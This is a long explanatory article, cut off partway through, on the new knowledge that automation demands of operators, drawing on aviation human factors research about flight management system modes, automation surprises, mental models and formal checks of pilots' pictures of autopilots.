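# New Knowledge Demands Created by Automation: What People Must Know to Work with Automated Systems

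## What is left for people to do when part of their work is automated?

Automation means giving a machine work that people used to do. It rarely takes over a whole job. An autopilot can hold an airliner on course, an infusion pump can deliver a drug at a steady rate, and an AI agent can rewrite part of a computer program, but a pilot, an anaesthetist or a programmer, called the operator, is still responsible for the outcome.

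An operator's old knowledge, of weather or physiology or code, is still useful after automation, but the operator also needs knowledge that nobody needed before: what the machine does in each situation, what it will do next, and how to fit human actions to it. Researchers worked out most of what they know about these demands in aviation. In the early 1980s airlines began to fly jets such as the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, nicknamed "glass cockpits" for their many video screens (Los Angeles Times, 1985). In these aircraft, experienced pilots used a capable machine to do a task they already knew well.

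### From direct control to supervisory control

A pilot flying by hand turns the control wheel, sees the aircraft bank, and corrects. Under supervisory control, the operator instead sets a goal and monitors the machine as it makes the moment-to-moment adjustments. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, described the pilot of a glass cockpit as a system manager who steps in only when a change is needed or something unforeseen happens.

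Automation changes how people find their mistakes. Someone steering by hand usually sees the effect of a wrong movement within seconds, but a wrong instruction to a computer may have no visible effect for a long time. To catch the mistake early, the operator has to know what the machine will eventually do with the instruction.

Many people in the aviation industry expected automation to reduce the need for expertise. If a computer navigates, calculates the descent and holds the aircraft steady, it seems to follow that the crew can be smaller or know less. FlightGlobal recalled that Boeing designed a three-person flight deck for the 767 alongside the two-pilot one, in case unions or regulators insisted on the larger crew. Woods and Sarter (1998) reported in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that people still seemed to think that spending more on automation would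 let them spend less on developing human skill, while competition pushed airlines to shorten their training courses.

Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, found that new cockpit equipment was highly reliable and that physical workload went down. But he added in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the same cockpits made heavy demands on planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring. As early as 1980, Wiener and Curry had argued in *Flight-Deck Automation* that engineers could already automate most cockpit functions, and that the open question was whether they should.

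### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automation might not bring this saving. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as power stations, where operators monitor largely automatic equipment from a control room.

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who think people are unreliable try to remove them from the system, but leave operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers do not know how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

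Taking over from an automated system is hard for someone who seldom does it. In studies Bainbridge cited, experienced operators changed a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong with the process, and they then need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

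Knowledge also fades without use, since people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge held that operators come to understand how a plant behaves only by using that understanding and seeing whether it worked, and she doubted that classroom teaching without practice would be remembered. Some of her contemporaries feared that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. Besides general knowledge, the operator needs a picture of the plant's present state. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one, but an operator who must act at once has no time for that.

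Monitoring is harder than it looks. Laboratory research on vigilance found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge also saw a logical problem in that designers install a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions. The operator can at best judge whether the results look acceptable, and even that requires knowing what correct behaviour would be at each moment.

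From this she drew her last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". The claim is tentative because her five-page paper reasons from examples and other people's experiments, and she did not measure training needs in any plant. Most of the knowledge she feared people would lose was also old knowledge of how the process behaves and how to control it by hand. She noted only near the end, drawing on a 1977 study by Enstrom and Rouse, that a person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Researchers who studied cockpits made this point their main subject.

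### The flight management system

Sarter and Woods studied the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, a set of linked computers, controls and displays that helps pilots plan and navigate a flight and can fly the aircraft along the planned path.

Pilots instruct the system in two places. The mode control panel has knobs for setting targets (airspeed, heading, altitude, vertical speed) and buttons for choosing a kind of automatic flight. If air traffic control asks for a new heading, the pilot dials it in, presses a button, and the aircraft turns. Each pilot also has a control display unit, a keyboard with a small screen, for programming the whole route ahead of time, with its speeds and altitudes. The data fill many pages, and the screen shows only one at a time.

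Lateral navigation steers the aircraft left and right along the programmed route. Vertical navigation, which pilots call VNAV, flies a climb or descent that the computer has calculated, including the "top of descent", the point at which the aircraft should leave its cruising altitude. The autothrottle sets the engines' thrust. To find out what this equipment is doing, pilots look at the mode display, a few abbreviations on the instrument that shows the aircraft's pitch and bank. The abbreviations name the settings now in force and those armed to take effect later.

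These parts interact, for example at the start of a descent. As a safeguard, vertical navigation will not take the aircraft below the altitude dialled in on the mode control panel. If the pilots program the descent correctly through the keyboard but forget to dial in a lower altitude, the aircraft flies past the top of descent at its cruising altitude and loses speed, even though nothing has failed. To anticipate this, a pilot has to know that the altitude set on one panel overrides the program entered on another, which pilots of older aircraft did not need to know.

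### Modes

A mode is a setting that determines which rules a machine follows, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. With caps lock on, for example, a keyboard's letter keys type capitals instead of lowercase letters.

Airbus A320 pilots entered either a rate of descent or an angle of descent, and the two looked almost the same on the display. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes what apparently happened before an A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew entered 33, meaning an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the system was in the other mode, in which 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed of about 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is roughly 800 feet per minute, so the crew had asked for a descent about four times as fast as they intended. The investigators also found other contributing factors.

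Pilots change many modes by pressing a button, but the system makes other, uncommanded changes itself, either on reaching a target or to protect a limit. When a climbing 737 reaches its target altitude, the system levels it off and switches to a mode that holds that altitude. If the controller then clears the flight to climb further, the pilot must set a new target altitude and also select a climb mode again. If a pilot selects a fixed rate of climb that the aircraft cannot sustain at a safe speed, the system reverts to a mode called level change, which maintains the speed. The rate of climb can then change sharply although nobody has touched a control.

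Some changes fall between the two kinds because a pilot triggers them without meaning to. The A320 had a mode called open descent, in which the engines went to idle and the programmed altitude limits no longer applied. A pilot could select it deliberately, but choosing a lower altitude also activated it if the aircraft was within 200 feet of the target altitude already set. Sarter and Woods concluded that this indirect activation contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990, because the pilot probably did not know the aircraft was within 200 feet of the target and so did not expect a mode change or look for one.

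Mode awareness is their term for an operator's ability to keep track of which mode is active, what it implies for the machine's behaviour, and what change is coming. With a simple device, an operator who had lost track of the mode could cause harm only by doing something wrong. A system that changes modes by itself can also do harm while the operator does nothing, and the error is then the failure to step in.

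### Mental models

The mode display shows a pilot the name of a mode, but not what that mode will do when the aircraft meets a speed limit ten minutes later. The pilot predicts that using a mental model, an internal picture of how the machine works. Sarter and Woods compared the indications in a glass cockpit to raw data, which become information only when someone interprets them.

According to Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, pilots' mental models of an automated system can leave out the engineering details, but they must cover how the system gets its information, what it controls and which targets it is working towards. A model that is incomplete or "buggy" (wrong in places) can still work for years if the pilot's flights never depend on the missing or faulty part.

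People build these models partly from what they already know. Woods and colleagues noted that users apply their understanding of an earlier device to a new one that looks similar, and fill the gaps by experimenting. They may also draw on their dealings with other people. In a simulator experiment by Sarter and Woods, some pilots entered a new target without activating any mode that would pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. A human copilot would have understood what they wanted, and the researchers suggested that the pilots were treating the system like a colleague.

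### Three questions from the cockpit

Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on a three-year study of crews who flew the Boeing 757 at two American airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Wiener summed up the difficulty in the three questions he said pilots asked most often in such cockpits: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

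Pilots ask three questions about the automation, rather than about the weather, the route or the aircraft itself: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods matched these questions to problems that pilots had described to them. Pilots ask what the system is doing when they lose track of its current targets, and they typically ask why it did something after an uncommanded mode change. Pilots with a faulty mental model of the system struggle to say what it will do next. Sarter and Woods later added a fourth question, about how the crew had got into a mode.

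### How the claim took shape

For a 1992 paper, Sarter and Woods surveyed pilots at one airline about times the automation had surprised them, and watched ten crews in training. They concluded that a detailed understanding of the automation's modes was "a demanding new knowledge requirement for the glass cockpit pilot", who also had to know how the modes interact and which to use in which circumstances. In 1994 they published a simulator experiment with twenty pilots, in which they distinguished knowing how the system works from knowing how to work the system. They listed the need for new knowledge among the drawbacks of automation, along with new things to attend to and new kinds of error.

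*Behind Human Error*, which they wrote with Leila Johannesen and the physician Richard Cook, extended the claim beyond aviation with studies of anaesthetists and their computerised devices. It also gave a reason why the demand does not fade as machines improve. Well-engineered automation handles routine situations, so people most need knowledge for rare and difficult ones, and someone has to pay to keep that knowledge usable. This is close to Bainbridge's last irony, but it covers knowledge of the machine as well as of the process.

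*Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) examines events in which a crew finds the automation doing something unexpected or failing to do something expected. A year later, Woods and Sarter cited that chapter to support their claim that the data consistently show that new levels and types of automation create new knowledge requirements, because people become managers and anomaly handlers. In *Cockpit automation is still very much a work in progress*, an article in the aviation publication AIN, Woods called it a myth that investing more in automation reduces the investment needed in human expertise.

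Sarter and Woods contributed to all the works from 1992 to 1998, and the later ones rely on data from the earlier ones, so together they provide less independent confirmation than their number may suggest. Woods's remark about the myth also goes further than the studies do. Sarter and Woods documented what pilots did not know about the automation, but they did not compare the total that a pilot had to learn before and after it was introduced. Automation can remove some things to learn while adding others. According to AIN, pilots of older aircraft had to keep a moving three-dimensional picture of the flight in their heads, and screens took over part of that work.

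The limited evidence on how much there is to learn in total comes mostly from people who ran the training. Managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that took more time to teach than the airlines had. Eric Norber of Pan Am Academy, a flight school, told AIN that up to half of the pilots moving to new aircraft at regional airlines failed their training on the electronic displays and the flight management system. His academy sold courses on these systems, and many regional pilots came to these cockpits with little flying experience, so his figure is weak evidence about veteran crews.

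## What must an operator know about an automated system?

Training managers told Woods and Sarter that pilots had more to learn about how the automation works, "but especially how to work the system in different situations". Sarter and Woods had drawn the same distinction after their simulator experiment. The distinction is between being able to describe a system's rules and being able to get a particular result from it at a particular moment.

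On a Boeing 737-300, the pilot starts the takeoff by moving the thrust levers forward and pressing a button, and the autothrottle then pushes the levers on to takeoff thrust. From 64 knots upwards, the levers stay wherever the pilot puts them. Below that speed, if the pilot pulls them back, the autothrottle will push them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. A pilot who has to stop at 40 knots must therefore disconnect the autothrottle as well as follow the usual procedure of pulling the levers back, reversing the thrust and braking. The pilot must work this out from knowing about the 64-knot threshold, while the aircraft is accelerating down the runway. Three of the twenty pilots in the experiment could describe how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff but did not apply that knowledge to stopping.

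Sarter and Woods wrote that meeting the new knowledge demand created by automation takes "much more than simply a new list of facts". Such a list is organized by the machine's parts, but a pilot starts from a situation and has to find the fact that matters in it.

They wanted pilots to know the system's "functional structure", meaning how it behaves in different flight situations. Their experiment covered six areas of this knowledge. Pilots had to find information among the computer's many pages, and to know which conditions a mode needs before it will engage and how to get out of it. They also had to know the logic of the programmed flight, the effects of a partial failure, the limits the system protects, and the alternative ways of doing a task.

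Some of this knowledge is unlike anything a pilot learns by flying manually. For example, lateral navigation steers only towards waypoints, never away from them. To fly outwards from a radio beacon along a given line, the pilot has to create a waypoint further along the line and let the system fly to it. Pilots also need to know that if the aircraft loses the radio signal guiding it down to the runway, the system's response depends on height. Above 1,500 feet the aircraft continues down at its current rate, but below 1,500 feet both autopilots disconnect.

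### Four requirements

Sarter and Woods set out what a pilot must do to be able to work the system:

- learn about all the available options;
- learn and remember how to use them in varied circumstances, above all in those that are rare but difficult or critical;
- learn and remember the inputs that invoke each option;
- learn and remember where to find, and how to interpret, the indications of which option is active or armed and what its targets are.

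A crew needs all of this knowledge to understand why a descent fails to begin. Suppose a 737-300 is cruising at 33,000 feet and the crew has correctly programmed a descent to 11,000 feet, but nobody has changed the altitude on the mode control panel, which still reads 33,000. The aircraft reaches the top of descent with vertical navigation active and stays level.

An operator must know what other modes are available. The 737-300 had at least five mechanisms for changing altitude, at different levels of automation, so the crew did not depend on the programmed descent. Level change holds a speed while the aircraft climbs or descends to the altitude set on the panel. Vertical speed mode holds a rate of climb or descent that the pilot has chosen. A pilot who knows these modes can start down in one of them and return to the program later, though returning also takes knowledge. Pilots surveyed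 by Sarter and Woods described leaving a programmed descent because a controller had asked for an unexpected level-off or turn, and then not knowing whether vertical navigation would put them back on track if they selected it again.

**When to use each mode.** Vertical navigation suits a descent that is unlikely to change, because the computer can plan the whole path in advance. The simpler modes suit a sudden instruction, but the pilot has to remember more. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quoted a Boeing 757 captain's report of an approach that began at 10,000 feet. The first officer dialled in 6,100 feet and chose flight level change, the 757's counterpart of level change. The captain pointed out that this mode gave no protection for the altitude restrictions later in the approach, so the crew had to observe them themselves.

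The approach mode, which follows radio beams down to the runway, is the clearest example of why rare and critical circumstances need emphasis. Controllers seldom ask a crew to break off an approach once the aircraft is on the beams, but when they do, another aircraft may be in the way. One crew in the survey had to stop descending and turn 90 degrees left while on the beams. The pilots selected the modes for holding altitude and for turning to a heading, but neither engaged. They eventually switched off all the automatic flight systems.

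An operator must know which inputs the system needs. For a programmed descent, a pilot must make entries at the keyboard, set a lower altitude on the mode control panel, and press the vertical navigation button. In the example, the crew left out only the altitude. The steps involve two places in the cockpit, and making the keyboard entries gives a pilot no cue to use the panel.

The right input can also be hard to guess. To leave the approach mode once it had captured both beams, a 737-300 pilot could press the go-around buttons on the thrust levers, retune the first navigation radio, or turn off the autopilot and both flight directors (the guidance bars on the pilots' displays). Pressing the approach button a second time did nothing. One of Woods and Sarter's informants called "click it off" the most important thing to learn, but following that advice also requires knowing which controls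 to use.

The inputs a system requires can also change over time. Three slightly different versions of the flight management software were in use during the survey, and they required different formats for entering an altitude restriction on the approach. Sarter and Woods received 54 reports of data entry problems, which they attributed mainly to these differences. Pilots also said that the message "Invalid Entry" did not help them find the right format.

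**Indications.** When the example aircraft fails to descend, the mode display still shows vertical navigation as active, and the keyboard unit still holds the right program. The clue is the number 33,000 on the mode control panel, but the pilot has to look there and know that this number limits the program.

When two displayed values seem equally authoritative, an operator must also know which one the system uses. Before takeoff, a pilot can set a pointer on the engine display to the intended thrust, but the autothrottle uses a value shown on one of the computer's pages. If the two differ, a pilot who relies on the pointer will expect the wrong thrust.

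Sherry, Feary and colleagues also found that pressing the single vertical navigation button can start any of several behaviours, and that one label on the mode display stands for several of them. A pilot can therefore read the label correctly and still not know what the aircraft is about to do. Crews cannot count on noticing a misreading from the aircraft's motion in time to correct it. In Johnson and Pritchett's (1995) *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, airline pilots flew simulated approaches in a mode that holds an angle of descent. On one approach the experimenter triggered the vertical speed mode instead, which caused a rapid descent. Ten of the twelve pilots did not detect it until the aircraft was well off its path.

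### One symptom, several causes

A pilot who memorised the rule "if the aircraft does not descend, dial in a lower altitude" would solve the problem in the descent example, but another crew in the survey had the same symptom for a different reason. Their planned cruising altitude was 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the cruising altitude in the computer, and the descent did not begin when they reached the top of descent.

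By the time they had worked this out, their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started down, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path. The aircraft accelerated to its maximum speed and set off an alert at air traffic control. The memorised remedy would not have corrected the entry that caused the problem.

The altitude rule also applies outside programmed descents. On the 737-300, a pilot had to dial in a lower altitude before selecting the approach mode, or the aircraft would stay at its current altitude. Eight of the twenty pilots in the experiment forgot and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

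Current equipment from other manufacturers has the same rule in slightly different forms. Garmin's *Vertical Navigation Modes (VNAV)* specifies that the selected altitude must be at least 75 feet below the aircraft before vertical navigation will capture a descent. Selecting another vertical mode also returns vertical navigation from active to armed, and the pilot must know how the two states look on the display to tell them apart. Honeywell's *EASy Avionics Part 4*, written for pilots of Dassault Falcon business jets, recommends setting the lower altitude before the top of descent. A pilot can carry the general idea from one aircraft to another but must relearn the details.

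### Four questions about each mode

Sarter and Woods's requirements leave open what it means to have learned an option. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave a more exact answer. They presented airline pilots with descriptions of five events in which automation that was working properly had surprised a crew, and asked them to explain what had happened. They concluded that, for each mode, a pilot should know:

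- what the mode controls, such as the aircraft's pitch or its thrust;
- what data about the aircraft's present state it uses;
- what targets it pursues, and where those targets come from;
- what happens when it reaches a target or fails to reach one.

In the descent example, vertical navigation controls the aircraft's path and speed. Its calculations depend on the aircraft's altitude, ground speed and distance from the waypoint. Its targets are the altitudes and speeds in the program, but the aircraft levels off when it descends to the altitude set on the mode control panel. With the panel set to 33,000 feet, the aircraft is already at that altitude when it reaches the top of descent, so it stays there. A pilot who can answer all four questions can work out why the aircraft did not descend, even without having met the problem before.

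Several of the events that Mauro and colleagues used depend on what happens when a mode reaches or misses its target. In one, an aircraft is climbing and has begun to level off at the altitude the pilot selected. The controller then assigns a new altitude below the aircraft's current height, and the pilot dials it in. The aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off, because the system has already entered a mode for capturing the first altitude and does not respond to the new one in that mode. The height at which capture begins varies with the aircraft's speed and rate of climb, so pilots cannot memorise it.

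In another event, a controller changes the runway shortly before the approach. The pilot enters the new runway correctly, but the aircraft never joins the new approach. Changing the runway can leave a gap in the programmed route, and if the computer does not close it, the aircraft continues on its last valid heading. The problem does not arise if the pilot makes the change before reaching a waypoint that both approaches share. A pilot who does not know about the gap will not understand why the same entry sometimes works and sometimes fails.

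An experienced pilot can explain some events from ordinary flying. One aircraft flew through the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline and had to come back to it from the other side. A pilot flying by hand would also overshoot after meeting the beam too fast and at too sharp an angle. But hand flying has no equivalent of the capture mode or the gap in the route, so automation adds those rules to what a pilot must learn.

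Mauro and colleagues proposed their four questions at the end of a study of pilots' explanations. They did not compare pilots trained to answer the questions with other pilots, so the list is well founded but has not been tested in training. Woods and Sarter complained that modes with the same purpose have different names on different flight decks, so it is useful that a pilot who moves to a new aircraft can ask the same questions about a mode with an unfamiliar name.

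Even complete answers give a pilot only a framework, as Mauro pointed out in his account of the project for Decision Research. The pilot has to keep filling it with current information about the active mode, the target and the aircraft's position. That requires knowing where the information is, paying attention to it, interpreting it correctly and combining it with what the crew intends to do.

### The price of flexibility

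The four questions deal with one mode at a time, and a pilot also has to choose between modes. Designers offer many modes so that pilots can pick the one that best fits the situation, but each mode gives pilots more to learn and makes the choice harder. In the survey, ten reports concerned tasks for which the system seemed to offer an overwhelming number of methods.

Three tasks in Sarter and Woods's simulated flight had two reasonable solutions each, so the researchers could observe how pilots chose between them. One solution used a simple mode on the mode control panel, while the other was more highly automated and required the pilot to enter data on the keyboard. Fourteen of the pilots had flown the 737-300 on regular routes, and six were about to finish their simulator training. The table shows each group's first choices.

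| Task | 14 experienced pilots | 6 newly trained pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Fly outwards from a beacon along a set line, at low altitude | 13 panel, 1 keyboard | 1 panel, 5 keyboard |
| Climb to 5,000 feet with a speed restriction | 11 panel, 3 keyboard | 6 panel |
| Make an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet because of other traffic | 3 panel, 11 keyboard | 5 panel, 1 keyboard |

Near the ground, the experienced pilots mostly used the panel, which needs fewer inputs and lets the pilot keep looking up. At 29,000 feet, most switched to the keyboard. They said they had time to program the descent at that height. They also preferred to change the program straight away, because switching to another mode and back made it harder to keep track of the active modes and targets.

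Sarter and Woods wrote in their discussion that the newly trained pilots tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the situation. Their own figures support this only for the first task. In the climb all six newly trained pilots used the simpler panel mode, and in the descent five of the six did. The figures fit better with what the same researchers wrote in a later paper, that less experienced pilots tended to rely on one mode across a wide range of circumstances. When changing altitude, the newly trained pilots nearly always chose level change, whether they were low and busy or high with time to spare. With only six pilots in the group, though, each one accounts for 17 percentage points.

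Experienced pilots seem to have learned to connect the options to features of the situation, such as height, the time available and the chance that a controller will change the plan. One of the newly trained pilots could not think of a second method for the first task.

Operators may not need to learn every option, although Sarter and Woods required it. They found that even experienced pilots kept up their skill with only some of the modes. Using a few familiar methods reduces what a pilot must learn and avoids some difficult decisions under pressure. Airlines encourage this habit. Many teach only a set of "basic" modes at first, though they disagree about which modes are basic, and the Flight Safety Foundation mentioned company policies that prohibit some modes or require others.

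A pilot who learns only a few modes can still end up in others, because the system can change modes on its own. A pilot who never selects level change, for instance, must still recognise it when the system reverts to it and know what the aircraft will do next. The other pilot may also select an unfamiliar mode. Sarter and Woods warned that two pilots who prefer different methods may struggle to check each other's inputs if neither fully understands the other's method. It may be reasonable to leave some modes unused, but a pilot needs to be able to interpret any mode that the system or the other pilot can activate.

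### Coordinating with the machine

Much of what an operator must know about an automated system resembles what close colleagues learn about each other, including what to expect and how to change what the other is doing. Woods and Sarter described automation surprises as breakdowns in coordination between the crew and the machine, rather than as failures of either one alone.

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) asks what coordination among people requires and how far machines could meet the same requirements. It starts from the idea of joint activity, an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating with one another. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), a longer paper from the same group, takes this idea from Herbert Clark's work on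 how people use language together.

Joint activity has four basic requirements. First, the participants enter into what the article calls a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work together and prevent breakdowns. It obliges anyone who drops out to tell the others. For instance, a driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the emergency lights to warn other drivers not to expect normal behaviour. Second, participants must be able to predict each other, because people can plan their own part only if they know roughly what the others will do. Third, they must be able to direct each other as conditions and priorities change. Finally, they need common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share.

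Common ground takes continual effort to maintain. In an army exercise that researchers observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander telephoned one of his staff to make sure he had seen it, because the display could not show who had noticed it.

In a cockpit, the pilot has to do most of this work. A pilot who can answer the four questions about each mode can predict the flight management system, but the system can do little to predict the pilot. Klein and colleagues observed that people often guess what a teammate is thinking from their own thoughts, and that this seldom works with machines, so the operator has to know what the machine will not infer.

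Adaptable machines are not necessarily easier to predict. According to the article, the more a system adjusts to the way its operator works, the more reluctant the operator may be to adjust in return, because the system's behaviour becomes confusing.

Predicting the machine is of limited use to an operator who cannot direct it. Woods and Sarter argued that seeing what is wrong with a machine's solution does not help operators much if they can influence it only by taking over completely. They must then either leave the whole job to the machine or do it all by hand, often while the situation is getting worse. The intermediate modes on the mode control panel give pilots an option between these extremes, and pilots in the survey spoke of "escaping" to the panel when the keyboard became too complicated. To use these modes, an operator has to know which parts of the task to take back and which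 to leave to the machine. Woods and Sarter also heard of pilots who waited too long to switch to a more direct method and kept trying to make a mode carry out what they had programmed.

To direct an automated system at the right time, an operator must also know when it is nearing its limits. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without any visible sign. The crew may learn of the problem only when the autopilot reaches its limit, and they must then take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. A human pilot would mention that the controls needed more and more effort, or the other pilot would see it. An alarm set at a fixed threshold is a poor substitute because it usually sounds too early, when nothing much is wrong, or too late to help. Where the automation gives no better sign, the operator has to know which conditions push it towards its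 limits and look for them.

*Ten Challenges* argues from research on human teamwork, with examples, and does not test its requirements in an experiment. It addresses designers and holds that machines should adapt to people's needs rather than make people adapt to them. In 2004 it judged that no existing or foreseeable automation could take on the full obligations of a human partner. At most, it envisioned a team member like a young child or a novice, who takes instructions literally and anticipates poorly. People who work with such a partner have to think ahead for both sides, and much of what pilots must learn about their automation helps them do this.

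## How simple can an operator's picture of the machine be and still be correct?

To anticipate what a machine will do, an operator needs a picture of how it works, and that picture has to leave most of the machine out. Asaf Degani, of NASA's Ames Research Center, and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, report in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* that more than 80 percent of the code in a modern airliner's automatic flight controls consists of logical statements, such as "if the pilot presses this button while that mode is active, switch to another mode". No pilot learns them all. The people who design displays and write manuals decide what to leave out, mostly by intuition. Degani and Heymann looked for a systematic way to find out whether a simplification is safe.

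Whether a simplified picture is correct depends on the operator's task. Suppose an operator presses a button and a machine moves from its starting state to its final state by one of two routes, depending on a condition inside it. If the operator only needs the machine to reach the final state, a picture with a single arrow from start to finish is correct. If one route passes through a dangerous state, such as deploying the thrust reversers in flight, the same picture is wrong. To tell which route the machine will take, the operator must then know that the condition exists and be able to see whether it holds, for example from an indicator light. The light would not help an operator who had never heard of the condition.

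### Running the machine and the picture together

To check an operator's picture against the machine, an analyst writes each as a list of states and a list of transitions between them. The operator triggers some transitions, and the machine makes others by itself. Degani and Heymann call the operator's picture the user model. It contains what a diligent pilot would come to believe from the display, the manual and the training, and it may differ from a real pilot's mental model.

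The analyst then runs the machine model and the user model together from their starting states. Each time the machine makes a transition that the display shows, the user model makes the matching one, and if the display does not show the transition, the user model stays in its current state. The analyst follows every possible sequence of events and examines each pair of states that can occur together.

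Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, demonstrate this with a vehicle transmission that has three gears. The driver changes between low, medium and high by pushing a lever up or down. The transmission also shifts by itself among three torque levels in low, two in medium and three in high. Pushing the lever up from either of the first two levels of low gear engages medium, but the same push from the third level engages high.

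The driver needs to know which gear the vehicle is in and which one comes next. Suppose the display shows the automatic shifts, and the manual divides low gear into two states, one before an automatic upshift, when pushing the lever leads to medium, and one after it, when pushing the lever leads to high. If the vehicle starts at the first level of low gear and shifts automatically to the second, a driver following the manual will push the lever expecting high but get medium.

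Heymann and Degani call this pair of states an error state, because the operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another. Their check also looks for blocking states, in which the machine can make a change that the display shows but the operator's picture omits. A pilot who had never learned that the 737's vertical speed mode can revert to level change would be in a blocking state when the new mode's name appeared on the display.

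An operator's picture may also include a change that the machine will not make. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes a case that the computer scientist Jan Bredereke found in telephone systems. A caller with call waiting knows how to put people on hold. When a conversation becomes alarming, the caller puts the other person on hold, rings the emergency number, and then tries to put the emergency operator on hold to pass on advice. The system does not allow emergency calls to be put on hold, so the caller is stuck. A check that follows the machine's own transitions can miss this mismatch because the expected change never occurs. Bredereke's check starts from what the user wants to achieve and looks for states in which the system prevents it.

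### The altitude that the autopilot does not capture

Degani and Heymann's main example is the autopilot of a common airliner. The pilot has set a target altitude and selected vertical speed mode. Some way below the target, the autopilot switches itself to capture mode, then to a mode that holds the altitude once the aircraft reaches it. If the pilot sets a lower altitude during capture, the aircraft can keep climbing, which is the kind of event Mauro and colleagues described.

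*Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) gives the exact condition for capture to start. In a climb, capture starts when the remaining height to the target equals *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the rate of climb and *a* is the vertical acceleration the autopilot uses to level off. Doubling the rate of climb therefore makes capture start four times as far below the target.

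An operator who believes that the autopilot always levels off at whatever altitude is set has a picture with three states: flying towards the set altitude, capturing it and holding it. The table compares this picture with the autopilot's behaviour during a climb from 5,000 to 9,000 feet in which capture happens to start at 7,000. The last three rows are alternative ways for the climb to end.

| Event | Autopilot's state | State in the operator's picture |
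|---|---|---|
| At 5,000 feet, the pilot sets 9,000 and selects vertical speed mode | Climbing towards 9,000 | Climbing towards 9,000 |
| The aircraft passes 7,000 feet | Capturing 9,000 | Capturing 9,000 |
| The aircraft reaches 9,000 feet | Holding 9,000 | Holding 9,000 |
| *Or:* at 8,500 feet, the pilot sets 8,000 | Descending to capture 8,000 | Descending to capture 8,000 |
| *Or:* at 8,500 feet, the pilot sets 6,000 | **Climbing without limit** | Descending to capture 6,000 |

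The autopilot stores the altitude at which capture started, 7,000 feet in this climb, and compares any new target with it. It will capture a new target above 7,000 feet, even if the aircraft has to descend to get there. If the new target is below 7,000 feet, the autopilot drops the capture, returns to vertical speed mode and keeps climbing. The operator expects the aircraft to level off, but it won't, and the autopilot is in a state that the operator's picture leaves out. The mode display reads "vertical speed", as it did at the start of the climb, when the aircraft was going to level off.

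This happened to a crew in 1989, according to a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System that Degani and Heymann quote. The aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet and had reached 26,500 in capture mode when the controller told the crew to descend to 24,000. The first officer set 24,000, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. There was no altitude warning, and neither pilot noticed the climb until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. At that rate, the unwanted climb had lasted more than six minutes.

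### One more state, and a way to see it

The picture needs a fourth state, climbing without limit. Degani and colleagues included it in their diagram of the autopilot by splitting vertical speed mode into two, one with a target altitude and one without. A pilot with this picture knows that entering a lower altitude can cancel the level-off.

The pilot still has to know which of the two states will follow. Before capture starts this is easy, because the autopilot compares the new target with the aircraft's present altitude, and the pilot can see both. During capture, the autopilot compares the new target with the altitude at which capture started, which no display shows. Degani and Heymann point out that a pilot could obtain that altitude only by watching for the automatic switch to capture mode and reading the altimeter at that instant.

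Neither the manual nor the training mentioned the comparison. Of the 89 airline pilots whom Mauro and colleagues asked to explain their event, 44 gave only acceptable explanations. But Degani and Heymann argue that teaching the rule would not be enough, because the pilots would know which number to compare but would have no practical way to get it.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, confirmed the problem in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (2001) with a model checker, a program that works through every state a system can reach. He started with a better-informed operator, who understands vertical speed mode but expects capture mode always to aim for the set altitude. He thought this belief plausible because the autopilot does capture the new altitude in most ordinary cases, and people's mental models concentrate on those. He wrote the autopilot's behaviour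 as a set of rules and reduced altitude to eleven levels. The program explored a few hundred states in a fraction of a second and found a sequence of events that ended in the unlimited climb.

Rushby then tried the picture that the training manual implied. According to the manual, changing the altitude during capture returns the autopilot to vertical speed mode. A reader would conclude that the usual rule for that mode applies and the aircraft levels off only if the new target is ahead of it. This picture is also wrong, in the opposite direction. The next table applies both pictures to the climb above, with the aircraft at 8,500 feet after capture started at 7,000.

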